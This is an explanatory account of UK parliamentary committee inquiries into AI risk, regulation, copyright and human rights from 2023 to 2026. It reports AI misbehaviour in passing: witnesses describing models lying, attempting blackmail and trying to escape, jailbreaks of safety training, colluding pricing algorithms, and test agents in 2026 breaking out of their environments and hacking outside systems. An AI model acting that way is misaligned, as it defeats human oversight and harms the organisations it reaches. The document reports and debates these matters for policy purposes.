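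The committee's specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, took a calmer view. He had told another Lords committee in 2017 that general AI was not in sight. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Griffiths, a Labour member, recalled that Wooldridge had urged the committee at the outset to keep its focus on the positive. Griffiths said he had disagreed. This is one member's recollection, but the public rarely learns what an adviser told a committee.

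### "Limited risk or existential risk"

On 19 September Stowell asked Phil Blunsom for a simple answer on whether large language models presented "limited risk or existential risk". Blunsom was a computer science professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells such models. According to the House of Lords transcript, he took existential risk to mean human extinction and limited risk to mean anything less, including threats to national security, disinformation and crime. He put language models in the limited category and saw no strong existential risk from them that called for a national response comparable to those for nuclear proliferation or climate change.

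Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the time, but called them a piece of the puzzle of building superintelligence. He thought the largest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would need to overcome human resistance. Some of his colleagues believed there might be only five years left to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20.

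Russell explained the gap by comparing a board game with a robot. AlphaGo could look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but a robot sends its motors a command every millisecond, so the same number of steps covers less than a tenth of a second. People can plan further ahead because they plan at several levels, deciding first to attend a committee meeting and only later which foot to move. He said that a machine able to plan in this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

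The two answers are compatible, since Blunsom was judging a product and Russell was judging the direction of research. The committee had confined its inquiry to language models, so Blunsom's answer was the relevant one, but this did not mean that the wider danger was small.

Stowell then asked what an existential risk would look like in practice. Russell described a system that pursues a badly chosen objective to its logical conclusion, for example by using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also described how a catastrophe could happen without superintelligence. Simple learning algorithms that compete to sell goods have learned to jointly keep prices high without communicating. Systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly shift opinion gradually, until Western countries and China fought a nuclear war without knowing why.

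Griffiths told him, "It frightened the life out of me." Baroness Harding, a Conservative, soon returned the discussion to risks "within the next one to three years".

The witnesses were more specific about that shorter timescale. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group had seen little or no direct evidence of AI in the cyberattacks his firm dealt with, and expected it to help attackers only slightly. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically sells protection against disinformation, estimated that a campaign like Russia's in the 2016 American election, which had cost at least $10 million, could now be run for about $1,000. In Logically's tests, the models' safeguards failed to stop 85% of the company's requests for disinformation.

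Russell's evidence on safeguards influenced the report more than his evidence on extinction. He said his group had found that adding gibberish or an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower to a question could make a model ignore its safety training. He wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, as nuclear operators must. The committee quoted his complaint that safety could not be added afterwards and asked the AI Safety Institute how to encourage systems that were safe by design.

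### How the committee ranked the dangers

The committee used a scale from the government's National Risk Register, which grades events by deaths, casualties and cost. A "minor" event kills up to eight people, and a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 or costs tens of billions of pounds. The committee placed existential risk outside the scale.

| Kind of harm | Main examples | Judgement | What the committee asked for |
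|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images, disinformation | Likely within three years, with minor to moderate effects | Expand existing protections |
| Societal | Discrimination, loss of privacy | Already a problem; not graded | Better ways to detect and reduce it |
| Catastrophic | Biological or chemical attack, destructive cyber tools, infrastructure failure | Not likely within three years, but possible | Warning signs and mandatory tests |
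| Existential | People hand over control, or AI pursues its own goals | Almost certainly not within three years; highly likely not within ten | Monitoring, without distraction from nearer risks |

The scale suits explosions and epidemics better than most of the harms on this list. It cannot measure the harm of being unfairly refused a job or a loan, which the committee left until the end of its chapter on risk, although the MPs had listed bias first. It also fits disinformation badly. The committee's reasonable worst case was interference that undermined confidence in a national election and led to long-term disagreement about the result, and it is hard to rate that harm as "moderate" by counting deaths.

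On catastrophic risk, the committee cited research in which language models identified pandemic-class pathogens, explained how to engineer them and suggested suppliers unlikely to alert the authorities. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that pandemics had well-understood warning signs but that nobody had set out equivalents for AI. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". This gap also weakens the committee's judgement that a catastrophe was unlikely, since members did not know what the warning signs would be.

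The committee's strongest recommendation was that the government develop mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, with powers to suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down. Members thought it naïve to rely on voluntary promises, because Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms and the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that the executives who made such promises could be replaced suddenly.

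The committee gave existential risk seven paragraphs. Its summary called wider concerns about the risk "exaggerated", and it said it hoped they would decline. It noted that Russell could not rule out a date within 20 years, and cited a survey in which some people in the industry saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Neither supports the committee's confident estimate for ten years, and it did not explain how it had reached that estimate.

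The committee also had little support for the claim that existential risk was a distraction. It cited a lawyer at Clifford Chance and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that the focus on existential risk distracted from immediate risks, and a company called Kairoi for the claim that it led to missed opportunities. The Lords AI committee had relied on two submissions for a similar claim in 2018.

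### Had policy narrowed?

The committee's evidence for a "pivot" was a timeline of decisions in 2023. In April the government told its new taskforce to build British AI capability and encourage adoption. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its work on risk. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, and ministers moved its work on adoption elsewhere. By then they had also disbanded two advisory bodies, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall, a former member of the AI Council, thought the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

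The spending figures are less one-sided. The Institute's budget was about £400 million up to the end of the decade, but ministers had promised £900 million for advanced computing in March 2023 and another £500 million in November. McLean said the work had remained balanced although the rhetoric had changed. The case is stronger on ministers' attention. Eight months after the government had promised central teams to help regulators with AI, the teams had 23 staff, and regulators did not know how they would operate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no AI governance specialists or data scientists.

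Members also argued that a country cannot lead on AI safety without a strong AI industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told them that people often learned the skills needed for safety research by working on commercial models. Hogarth, however, wanted to deal with national security before turning to the opportunities. When the report came out, Stowell warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", according to Burges Salmon.

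### Regulatory capture and open models

Her phrase closely matches one the committee had quoted from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The institute feared that dominant companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". The committee used the quotation in its argument about regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they govern. Companies may lobby for such rules, or officials may depend on industry experts because they know too little themselves. Groupthink can also cause capture without any bad faith.

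Some feared that large AI developers' warnings of catastrophe would lead governments to require licences or tests that small companies could not afford, protecting the large developers from competition. Andreessen Horowitz told the committee that this could create a "government-protected cartel". Neil Lawrence, who had sat on the AI Council, saw "a very serious danger" of regulatory capture.

A warning may be true even if the company issuing it has something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, also stood to gain from lighter rules, and the committee accepted that organisations might have an interest in playing risk up or down. Russell had told members that technology lobbies had spent 50 years fending off almost all legislation that would affect their business models. If he was right, regulatory capture usually leads to too little regulation.

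The committee raised conflicts of interest with Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before ministers appointed him. It found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, and commended his public service. But it wanted the government to publish more about how it managed such conflicts, including a statement within six months of an appointment that the safeguards were complete. By November 2024 the department had published the interests of its senior figures, which pleased Stowell.

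The committee also saw competition as a protection against capture. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes models that others can download and adapt, blamed past inaction for a market with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. The committee asked ministers to make competition an explicit policy aim and to avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open models.

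The committee's proposed power to recall models would work best on closed models, which companies can switch off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. After Meta's LLaMA leaked on to the forum 4chan, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks. Members thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and asked the AI Safety Institute for ways to track models after release.

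In her 17 April 2024 covering letter to the government's response, Donelan (2024) agreed that language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. Stowell (2024) welcomed this but criticised much of the rest of the response. She called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* reported that she also repeated the demand on competition. Donelan answered on 16 May that the government's strategy was balanced.

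### The debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, under a Labour government. Stowell thought the report's overall assessment still looked sound, although AI's ability to work autonomously was growing. She told peers that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was worried that people could lose control of the technology. According to Hansard, he said that a promise of safety for three years was "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer". He said that when he asked Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, for some good news, Hinton replied that it was a good time to be 76. Strasburger counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259 and objected to relying on hope.

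Strasburger argued that even a small probability of existential disaster justifies paying to prevent it, as with fire insurance, because people would get no second chance. He was a little unfair to the committee because he left out its ten-year estimate. He also admitted that he saw no obvious answer to loss of control, which weakens the comparison, since insurance is worth buying only if it covers the loss. His argument therefore supports spending on research and monitoring more clearly than it supports any particular law.

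Two Labour peers shared his concern. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it reported, said AI could pose an extinction risk and asked for safeguards like those in medicine and defence. Griffiths spoke of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb, and wanted to hear similar warnings from people inside the AI industry.

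The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that scientists disagreed. He said Yann LeCun of Meta considered the fears ridiculous, Hinton took them seriously, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was in between. Officials would monitor whether "autonomous harm" emerged, he added. He promised binding requirements for the companies building the most advanced models, but when peers asked about mandatory safety tests, he called the existing voluntary approach "the correct one".

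### What three years can justify

A forecast that nothing terrible will happen for three years is a reason to wait only if preparation takes less than three years, and the committee's own evidence suggested that it takes longer. The EU began work on its AI Act in 2019, and a lawyer told members that it would not take effect until around 2025. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, said that Parliament had passed its embryology law 12 years after the first IVF birth, and that lawmakers did not have that much time with AI.

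If a new law takes six years to make, as in the EU, a three-year forecast leaves no room for delay, while a ten-year forecast allows a delay of four years, until early 2028. The case for leaving existential risk until later therefore depends on the ten-year estimate, on which the committee had sought the least evidence.

There is still a case for a short horizon. Rules written too early can be foolish, and the committee cited the 1865 law that required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag. Governments can also act faster than the EU did, as ministers showed when they set up the taskforce within months. The request for reliable warning signs is more important than the forecast, because with them ministers would know when to stop waiting, which would make waiting safer.

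Some peers were soon considering much shorter periods than ten years. In the Lords debate *AI Systems* on 8 January 2026, Cass (2026) said she feared that the window for dealing with superintelligence was even shorter than the five years another peer had suggested. Three weeks later, according to Westminster Brief, a speaker quoted the AI Security Institute's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case. Both had a particular interest in the subject, and neither was speaking for a committee.

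The three-year period the committee considered ends in February 2027. In 2024 the committee wrote that agents able to roam the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks did not seem to exist yet, though it did not rule out sudden advances. By September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee had written to ministers about OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face.

### Weapons and human control

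In December 2023 another Lords committee, the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, published *Proceed with Caution*, on the more concrete danger of autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had discussed these weapons with MPs in 2016. The committee mainly recommended human control at every stage from a weapon's design to its use, and it also wanted AI kept out of nuclear command.

This remedy works because armed forces choose how much to delegate. Parliament can ask which officer approves a strike, what that officer knows and whether the officer has time to refuse. It works less well for a system that has escaped control, because people can no longer give it orders.

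In the Communications Committee's existential scenario, people might gradually hand over decisions to systems they do not understand, or a system might pursue its own goals. The committee cited the weapons report on the first possibility because governments might come to rely on AI's judgement in nuclear strategy. A rule that people must take such decisions would address that danger and would not require a forecast of superintelligence.

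### Copyright, 2024–2026

The Communications Committee later focused more on a harm already happening. In its 2024 report it said that some technology companies were using copyrighted work without permission and making vast profits from it. It wanted the government to settle the law, by new legislation if necessary, and to give writers, artists and publishers a way to check whether developers had trained models on their work.

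In the November debate Lord Kamall, a Conservative member, explained the companies' defence using the example of a guitarist, who may learn by listening to other people's records and owes money only for playing a particular song. The publishers' representative, Dan Conway, had told the committee that developers also copy and store the works they collect, which a listening guitarist does not do.

Ministers then consulted on letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Baroness Featherstone, a Liberal Democrat, had already told the House that there was no reliable way to opt out, and that owners who tried might make their work impossible to find online. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers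 to report on their progress.

The committee returned to the subject in its 2026 report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, and made five main recommendations. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* quotes the committee's warning that AI posed "substantial material risks" to the livelihoods of individual creators, who were already feeling the effects. The government presented its own report to Parliament on 18 March 2026, and by 22 May the committee had published the government's response to its recommendations.

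## Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025–2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks whether British laws and policies respect human rights, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. A year earlier, the new Labour government had promised in the King's Speech to legislate on the most powerful models. Ministers had still not introduced a Bill when the committee reported in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

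The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, the last in February 2026. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, was its special adviser. Lord Alton, a peer who belongs to no party, chaired the hearings. At the first, on 2 July, he read out seven draft terms of reference, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). They covered whether existing law protected people, how British plans compared with the EU's, and the effect of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that Britain has signed but not ratified. None of the seven mentioned catastrophe or loss of control, although the first, on how AI could affect human rights "for good or ill", was broad enough to include them.

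### Discrimination, privacy and redress

David Leslie, the ethics professor who spoke first, told members that AI systems do work that would otherwise need human intelligence but bear no responsibility for the results. He wanted regulators to trace the human decisions behind each system, including how its makers turned a goal into a numerical target for the software. Ravi Naik, a solicitor, asked whether a regulator would have the expertise to test software used in the welfare system or would simply defer to it.

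According to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*, campaigners told the committee in October that the government's approach would not deal with harms that AI can spread on a large scale. In the UK Parliament transcript, one witness expected the promised Bill to be too narrow even to manage the effects of ChatGPT, because the government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Campaigners on privacy and discrimination therefore had reason to be wary of a frontier AI law, since ministers could pass one without addressing present uses.

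Three lawyers gave evidence on the afternoon of 17 December. In that session's transcript, also titled *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether profiling by AI differed in principle from what economists had always done with statistics. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE replied that AI gives generalisations about groups a "veneer of neutrality". She said the law requires a decision about a person to rest on that person's own circumstances.

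Janis Wong of the Law Society added that decisions that look fair individually may still show a pattern of bias across many people. Louise Hooper, a barrister, said developers can write software to be fair to individuals or to groups, but very rarely to both. A bank, for example, might treat applicants with identical finances alike, or approve the same share of each ethnic group. Hooper regarded many such choices as political and wanted companies to disclose them. She also warned members not to be "hoodwinked" by companies that cite trade secrets, because courts routinely handle confidential material.

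In February the committee questioned the communications regulator Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI but none was dedicated to it. The witnesses wanted closer cooperation and more money, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough.

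### The hearing on the future of AI

Later on the afternoon of 17 December, the committee heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work and education at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Alton asked whether to look ahead with "apocalyptic apprehension" or to welcome AI's benefits. According to the transcript, also titled *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he quoted Stephen Hawking's prediction that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", and said the committee wondered what this meant for the human race.

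Mollick and Yampolskiy both said that big technology companies could not regulate themselves. Mollick said that even well-meaning companies cannot foresee the effects of such a general technology, and that the people behind ChatGPT had no idea it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy thought the companies could not control what they were building, and said that none had published even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence. Tests had already shown models lying, trying to escape and attempting blackmail, he said, but companies released them anyway with the results attached.

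Yampolskiy said prediction markets indicated that between 2027 and 2030 AI would match people at any work done on a computer, and he put the chance of this at about 90%. He said developers would then use that AI to build better AI, which would go on improving itself until it was superintelligent. He compared the gap between such a system and the cleverest humans to the gap between humans and squirrels. Because people could not predict what a superintelligent system would do, he argued, it was best never to build one.

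Lord Murray, a Conservative, asked how anyone could stop it. Yampolskiy said that no single tool would be enough. He first appealed to companies' self-interest, saying they could earn billions from narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures, without risking their own lives. He also wanted governments to ban the general kind. He suggested that officials could recognise it by its training data, because a general superintelligence would need nearly all the data available, whereas a biological tool might need only DNA data. But companies already train ordinary chatbots on very diverse data, so this test would catch them too. Yampolskiy said that his measures would at best delay the problem.

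Mollick distrusted forecasts. He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and industry insiders gave it 8%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in 2025. His example makes Yampolskiy's early dates look less alarmist, but it is also a reason not to put much weight on a figure like 90%.

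Mollick expected AI to remain very good at some tasks and poor at others. He thought it would change work and education for a decade even if development stopped immediately. Because officials could not predict AI's harms, he wanted them to watch for problems and respond quickly. He said some research suggested that AI companions were psychologically dangerous, while other research found that they reduced suicidal thoughts among very lonely people.

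A quick response works when officials can see the damage and repair it, but it would not work against a system that had already escaped their control. Mollick accepted that existential risk was a separate discussion. He also told members that companies released almost every model to the whole world at once, but four months later Anthropic withheld Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous.

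Swayne, who had read the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, connected superintelligence to the right to life and asked the witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven" and told him that a bunker would not help. Mollick gave "a four or a five", but asked members not to let his answer stop them from listening to "the 11s".

Finally, Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development in Britain, hoping other countries would follow. He said research could resume if anyone learned to control it. Mollick wanted a fast-moving advisory or regulatory body that stayed close to frontier AI development, and public investment in a few useful areas such as tutoring. To show how fast AI was improving,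 he cited GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts blindly compared work by people and models. They preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time that summer, he said, and a model released the week before the hearing had scored above 70%.

### The minister's case for existing regulators

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was the last witness, on 25 February 2026. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he argued that existing law covers AI, and that equality and data protection law apply in the same way whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. He thought ministers could regulate better when they could name a specific harm.

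Narayan's main example was online safety. The government had found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so it was asking Parliament for powers to include them. Earlier that afternoon, Microsoft's witness had called the government's AI plan "a sensible start", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. She asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release. Narayan could name only the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance afterwards. He considered AI more like the internet than a medicine, and said that the AI Security Institute (AISI) made up for the difference by studying models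 before release.

Checking afterwards depends on somebody noticing the harm. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, so a regulator may never investigate. The Institute's early access also depended on companies' consent. Narayan saw no need to give it a statutory basis because no other country had such good access.

Chi Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across AI as a whole, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked for them. This was the weakest part of his evidence, because the government could hardly claim to be filling the gaps if it had not looked for them all.

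He also welcomed a change in international discussion. He said that about 250 people had discussed "super long-term risk" at Bletchley in 2023, whereas the summit he had just attended in India drew 250,000 and dealt with harms people were already experiencing. In July he assured another committee that he took existential scenarios very seriously, though he thought them unlikely.

### What the committee recommended

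The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, with 20 recommendations. It quoted Lefley in the summary: "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights."

| Recommendation | What it involves | Evidence the committee had heard |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Bill | Stricter duties for riskier systems, and full effect for the Council of Europe convention | Hooper on gaps in consumer and product safety law; Naik on inconsistent legal definitions of AI |
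| A single regulator | An independent statutory body that sets codes of practice, monitors harms and punishes breaches | Regulators on scarce resources; Narayan on the missing gap analysis |
| Bans | No subliminal techniques, emotional inference, or inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data | Leslie on software that judges employees' enthusiasm; Wong on the EU's bans |
| Prior approval | Permission before anyone provides or deploys a high-risk system | Narayan's answers to Chakrabarti |
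| Duties on developers | Checks by everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the risk | Leslie on tracing decisions from the design stage; Hooper on contracts between businesses |

The committee disagreed most with ministers about developers' responsibilities. Narayan's department had written that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". In its summary, the committee complained that powerful developers were free to pass liability on to these organisations, which often had fewer resources and were worse placed to spot the risks. It proposed a duty of due diligence on developers. This would not fully address the complaint about liability, because a developer could make every reasonable check and still release a system that harmed someone.

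The committee also addressed a problem MPs had encountered in 2018, when Durham police defended their reoffending tool by saying that an officer always took the final decision. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the notice the committee issued with its report, said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" did not amount to meaningful involvement.

### The ban on systems that escape control

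One recommendation, quoted by Rijo, went well beyond these subjects by proposing to prohibit the "development and provision" of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm". The proposal specifically included systems with "the capacity to evade effective human control". A formal recommendation now covered both superintelligence and loss of control, though its wording does not mention extinction.

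Earlier committees had not gone nearly so far. In 2023 MPs doubted that even a pause in development was "deliverable", and in 2024 the Lords asked for mandatory tests and a power to recall models.

The proposal is close to Yampolskiy's, but the committee based it on the danger to human rights, while he had stressed national security. It also named AGI, which he expected to arrive first. He hoped for a worldwide ban, while the committee asked Britain to keep a leading role at summits and seek to join international agreements on AI safety.

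Yampolskiy may not have been the main influence on the committee's support for a ban. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had become the committee's chair by the time of publication, was promoting a bill to ban superintelligence, which more than 70 MPs and peers supported and the government rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The transcripts list Sobel at the lawyers' panel on 17 December but not at Yampolskiy's. In January, members had also heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI (Joint Committee on Human Rights). Sobel's colleagues accepted the ban, and ten members attended the meeting, chaired by Alton, that agreed the report.

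The ban would be difficult to apply. Someone would have to judge whether a system could evade control, preferably before its developer finished building it, and British regulators have no power to test models before release. The committee left the exact list of prohibited practices to a public consultation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also did little to publicise the proposal. The summary calls for bans on the most dangerous "uses" of AI, which does not suggest a ban on building AI systems. The notice gives subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as examples, and Sobel's statement in it does not mention superintelligence. Swayne's argument about the right to life is no more prominent. The contents list has separate headings for equality, privacy and effective remedy, and groups the remaining rights together.

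The committee's report reflected less of Mollick's evidence. The committee preferred broad principles in the Act and detailed codes of practice that officials could update faster, which would partly meet his request for quick policymaking. The headings in the chapter on remedies all concern regulation, and none covers his proposal for public investment in tutoring.

### The overdue reply

The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners complained to the Prime Minister that it had not appeared. They asked for a Bill, a regulator, bans and ratification of the convention, but did not mention superintelligence. Privacy International signed the letter, and its director of strategy had given evidence to the inquiry. The charity said in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint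 Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

The closest thing to a reply was a letter to a different committee. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who was planning a hearing on AI security, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was slightly more open than his position in February, when he defended the existing arrangements, but it did not commit ministers to any action.

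## Commons inquiry into AI safety, 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their instructions, and some broke out of their test environments and into outside systems. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, how confident ministers were in companies' pre-release testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

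Onwurah also complained about Matt Clifford, who had represented Rishi Sunak at the Bletchley summit. Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to stay there while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a "clear conflict of interest".

### The government's explanation

Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave the Commons the government's account in *Artificial intelligence update*. He wrote that every incident had happened in a testing or development environment, that testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards in some cases, and that some models still treated their environment as a simulation after they had reached the real internet. He said existing security measures and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

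The claim that the right precautions were already known was meant to reassure, but it also supports compulsory rules. If it is true, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world and the government's own institute had failed to take those precautions. Narayan also said that the organisations the agents affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. This had not protected them, which suggests that any new duty should fall on the people running the agents.

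Most of the measures he listed were defensive. They included £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services. He promised to consider whether cybersecurity guidance should cover autonomous systems in more detail, but did not address Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments.

The government's position on AI legislation became less clear between 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister, told MPs that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 ministers had refused to support a ban on superintelligence but were leaving room for narrower measures on national security. On 23 September Narayan told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business,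 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had published in *The Times*. Two weeks later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Byrne's committee had meanwhile invited four companies to a hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) says the session would contribute to work on Britain's economic strategy for AI, but the questions it suggested were about safety. The committee asked whether the law should require independent testing before release, what would stop competition from lowering standards, and whether companies would accept compulsory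 reporting of deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". Earlier committees had left loss of control out of the questions they published in advance, and witnesses or members had raised it instead, but this committee included it from the start.

### The hearing of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses on three panels, an hour apart. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, appeared first, with the AI researcher Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, is not listed, although Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, had reported in September that he had been invited to Parliament.

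Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario that a peer had quoted in the Lords in January. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he told members companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. He had resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe that it "would not behave responsibly around the creation of this technology". He also alleged that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts, and said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public.

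Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous. He said that whether it was dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". But he had left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since. Kokotajlo had left earlier that year, so both men's first-hand knowledge of OpenAI was about two years old. Their account of how a company can soften or withhold its own findings is still useful, because a voluntary system relies on companies to report such findings.

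One of the former OpenAI researchers also told MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. The figure is second-hand and so is poor evidence of the size of the risk, but it suggests that some people inside the laboratories discuss the danger in numbers they would rarely use in public.

The committee put this evidence to the companies straight away. Lord Booth-Smith, a serving peer and Sunak's former chief of staff, spoke for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Three of the four had "policy" in their job titles. MPs therefore heard first from researchers who had left the industry, then mostly from executives whose job was to deal with governments. The people who run the tests would have been better placed to answer questions about how a company contains its agents.

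The companies disagreed about the rules. The next day, Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's launch notice that members had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". A chair who wants legislation has some reason to stress division, because a united industry is harder to overrule. Still, companies that disagreed about the rules could not offer Parliament a common alternative to legislation.

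The last panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones from the business department. According to Byrne, officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. There is little reason to doubt this, because Narayan's letter and Breese's article support it.

### Safety as a condition of growth

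The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. MPs' previous inquiry into AI governance had taken 19 months. The report opens with the potential economic gains from AI. Using an OECD estimate, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom gives roughly £12 billion and £120 billion.

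The committee argued that Britain would get these gains only if AI spread through the economy, which would not happen unless people trusted it. The summer's incidents had damaged trust, so better control of the risks would help growth. The committee also thought Britain could earn money by selling AI testing and assurance abroad. In 2024 the Lords had feared that caution about remote dangers would make the country miss opportunities. Byrne's committee instead treated the lack of controls as the threat to growth.

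The argument depends mainly on the link between trust and adoption, which is thinly supported. The committee gave no source for its statement that AI's benefits depend on trust. Witnesses to its own workforce inquiry described other obstacles, such as small firms whose accounts were too disorganised for AI to use, and more than half of small firms were using AI anyway. A serious accident might change that quickly. In 2018 AI researchers told the Lords that they feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

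The growth argument justifies as much regulation as people need to feel confident, which might be more or less than preventing a catastrophe would require. Incidents damage trust only when the public hears about them, so an escape that a company kept quiet would be just as dangerous without reducing confidence.

The committee therefore made a separate argument about danger, writing that frontier AI was "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". It cited five answers numbered between 6 and 23, which suggests that they came from the first panel, before the companies had spoken. It added that Chinese developers were releasing more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released, so systems built abroad could become common throughout the British economy.

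### The ten gaps

Britain has no legislation specifically for the safety of frontier AI. The committee divided what was missing into ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives public bodies access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are too weak.
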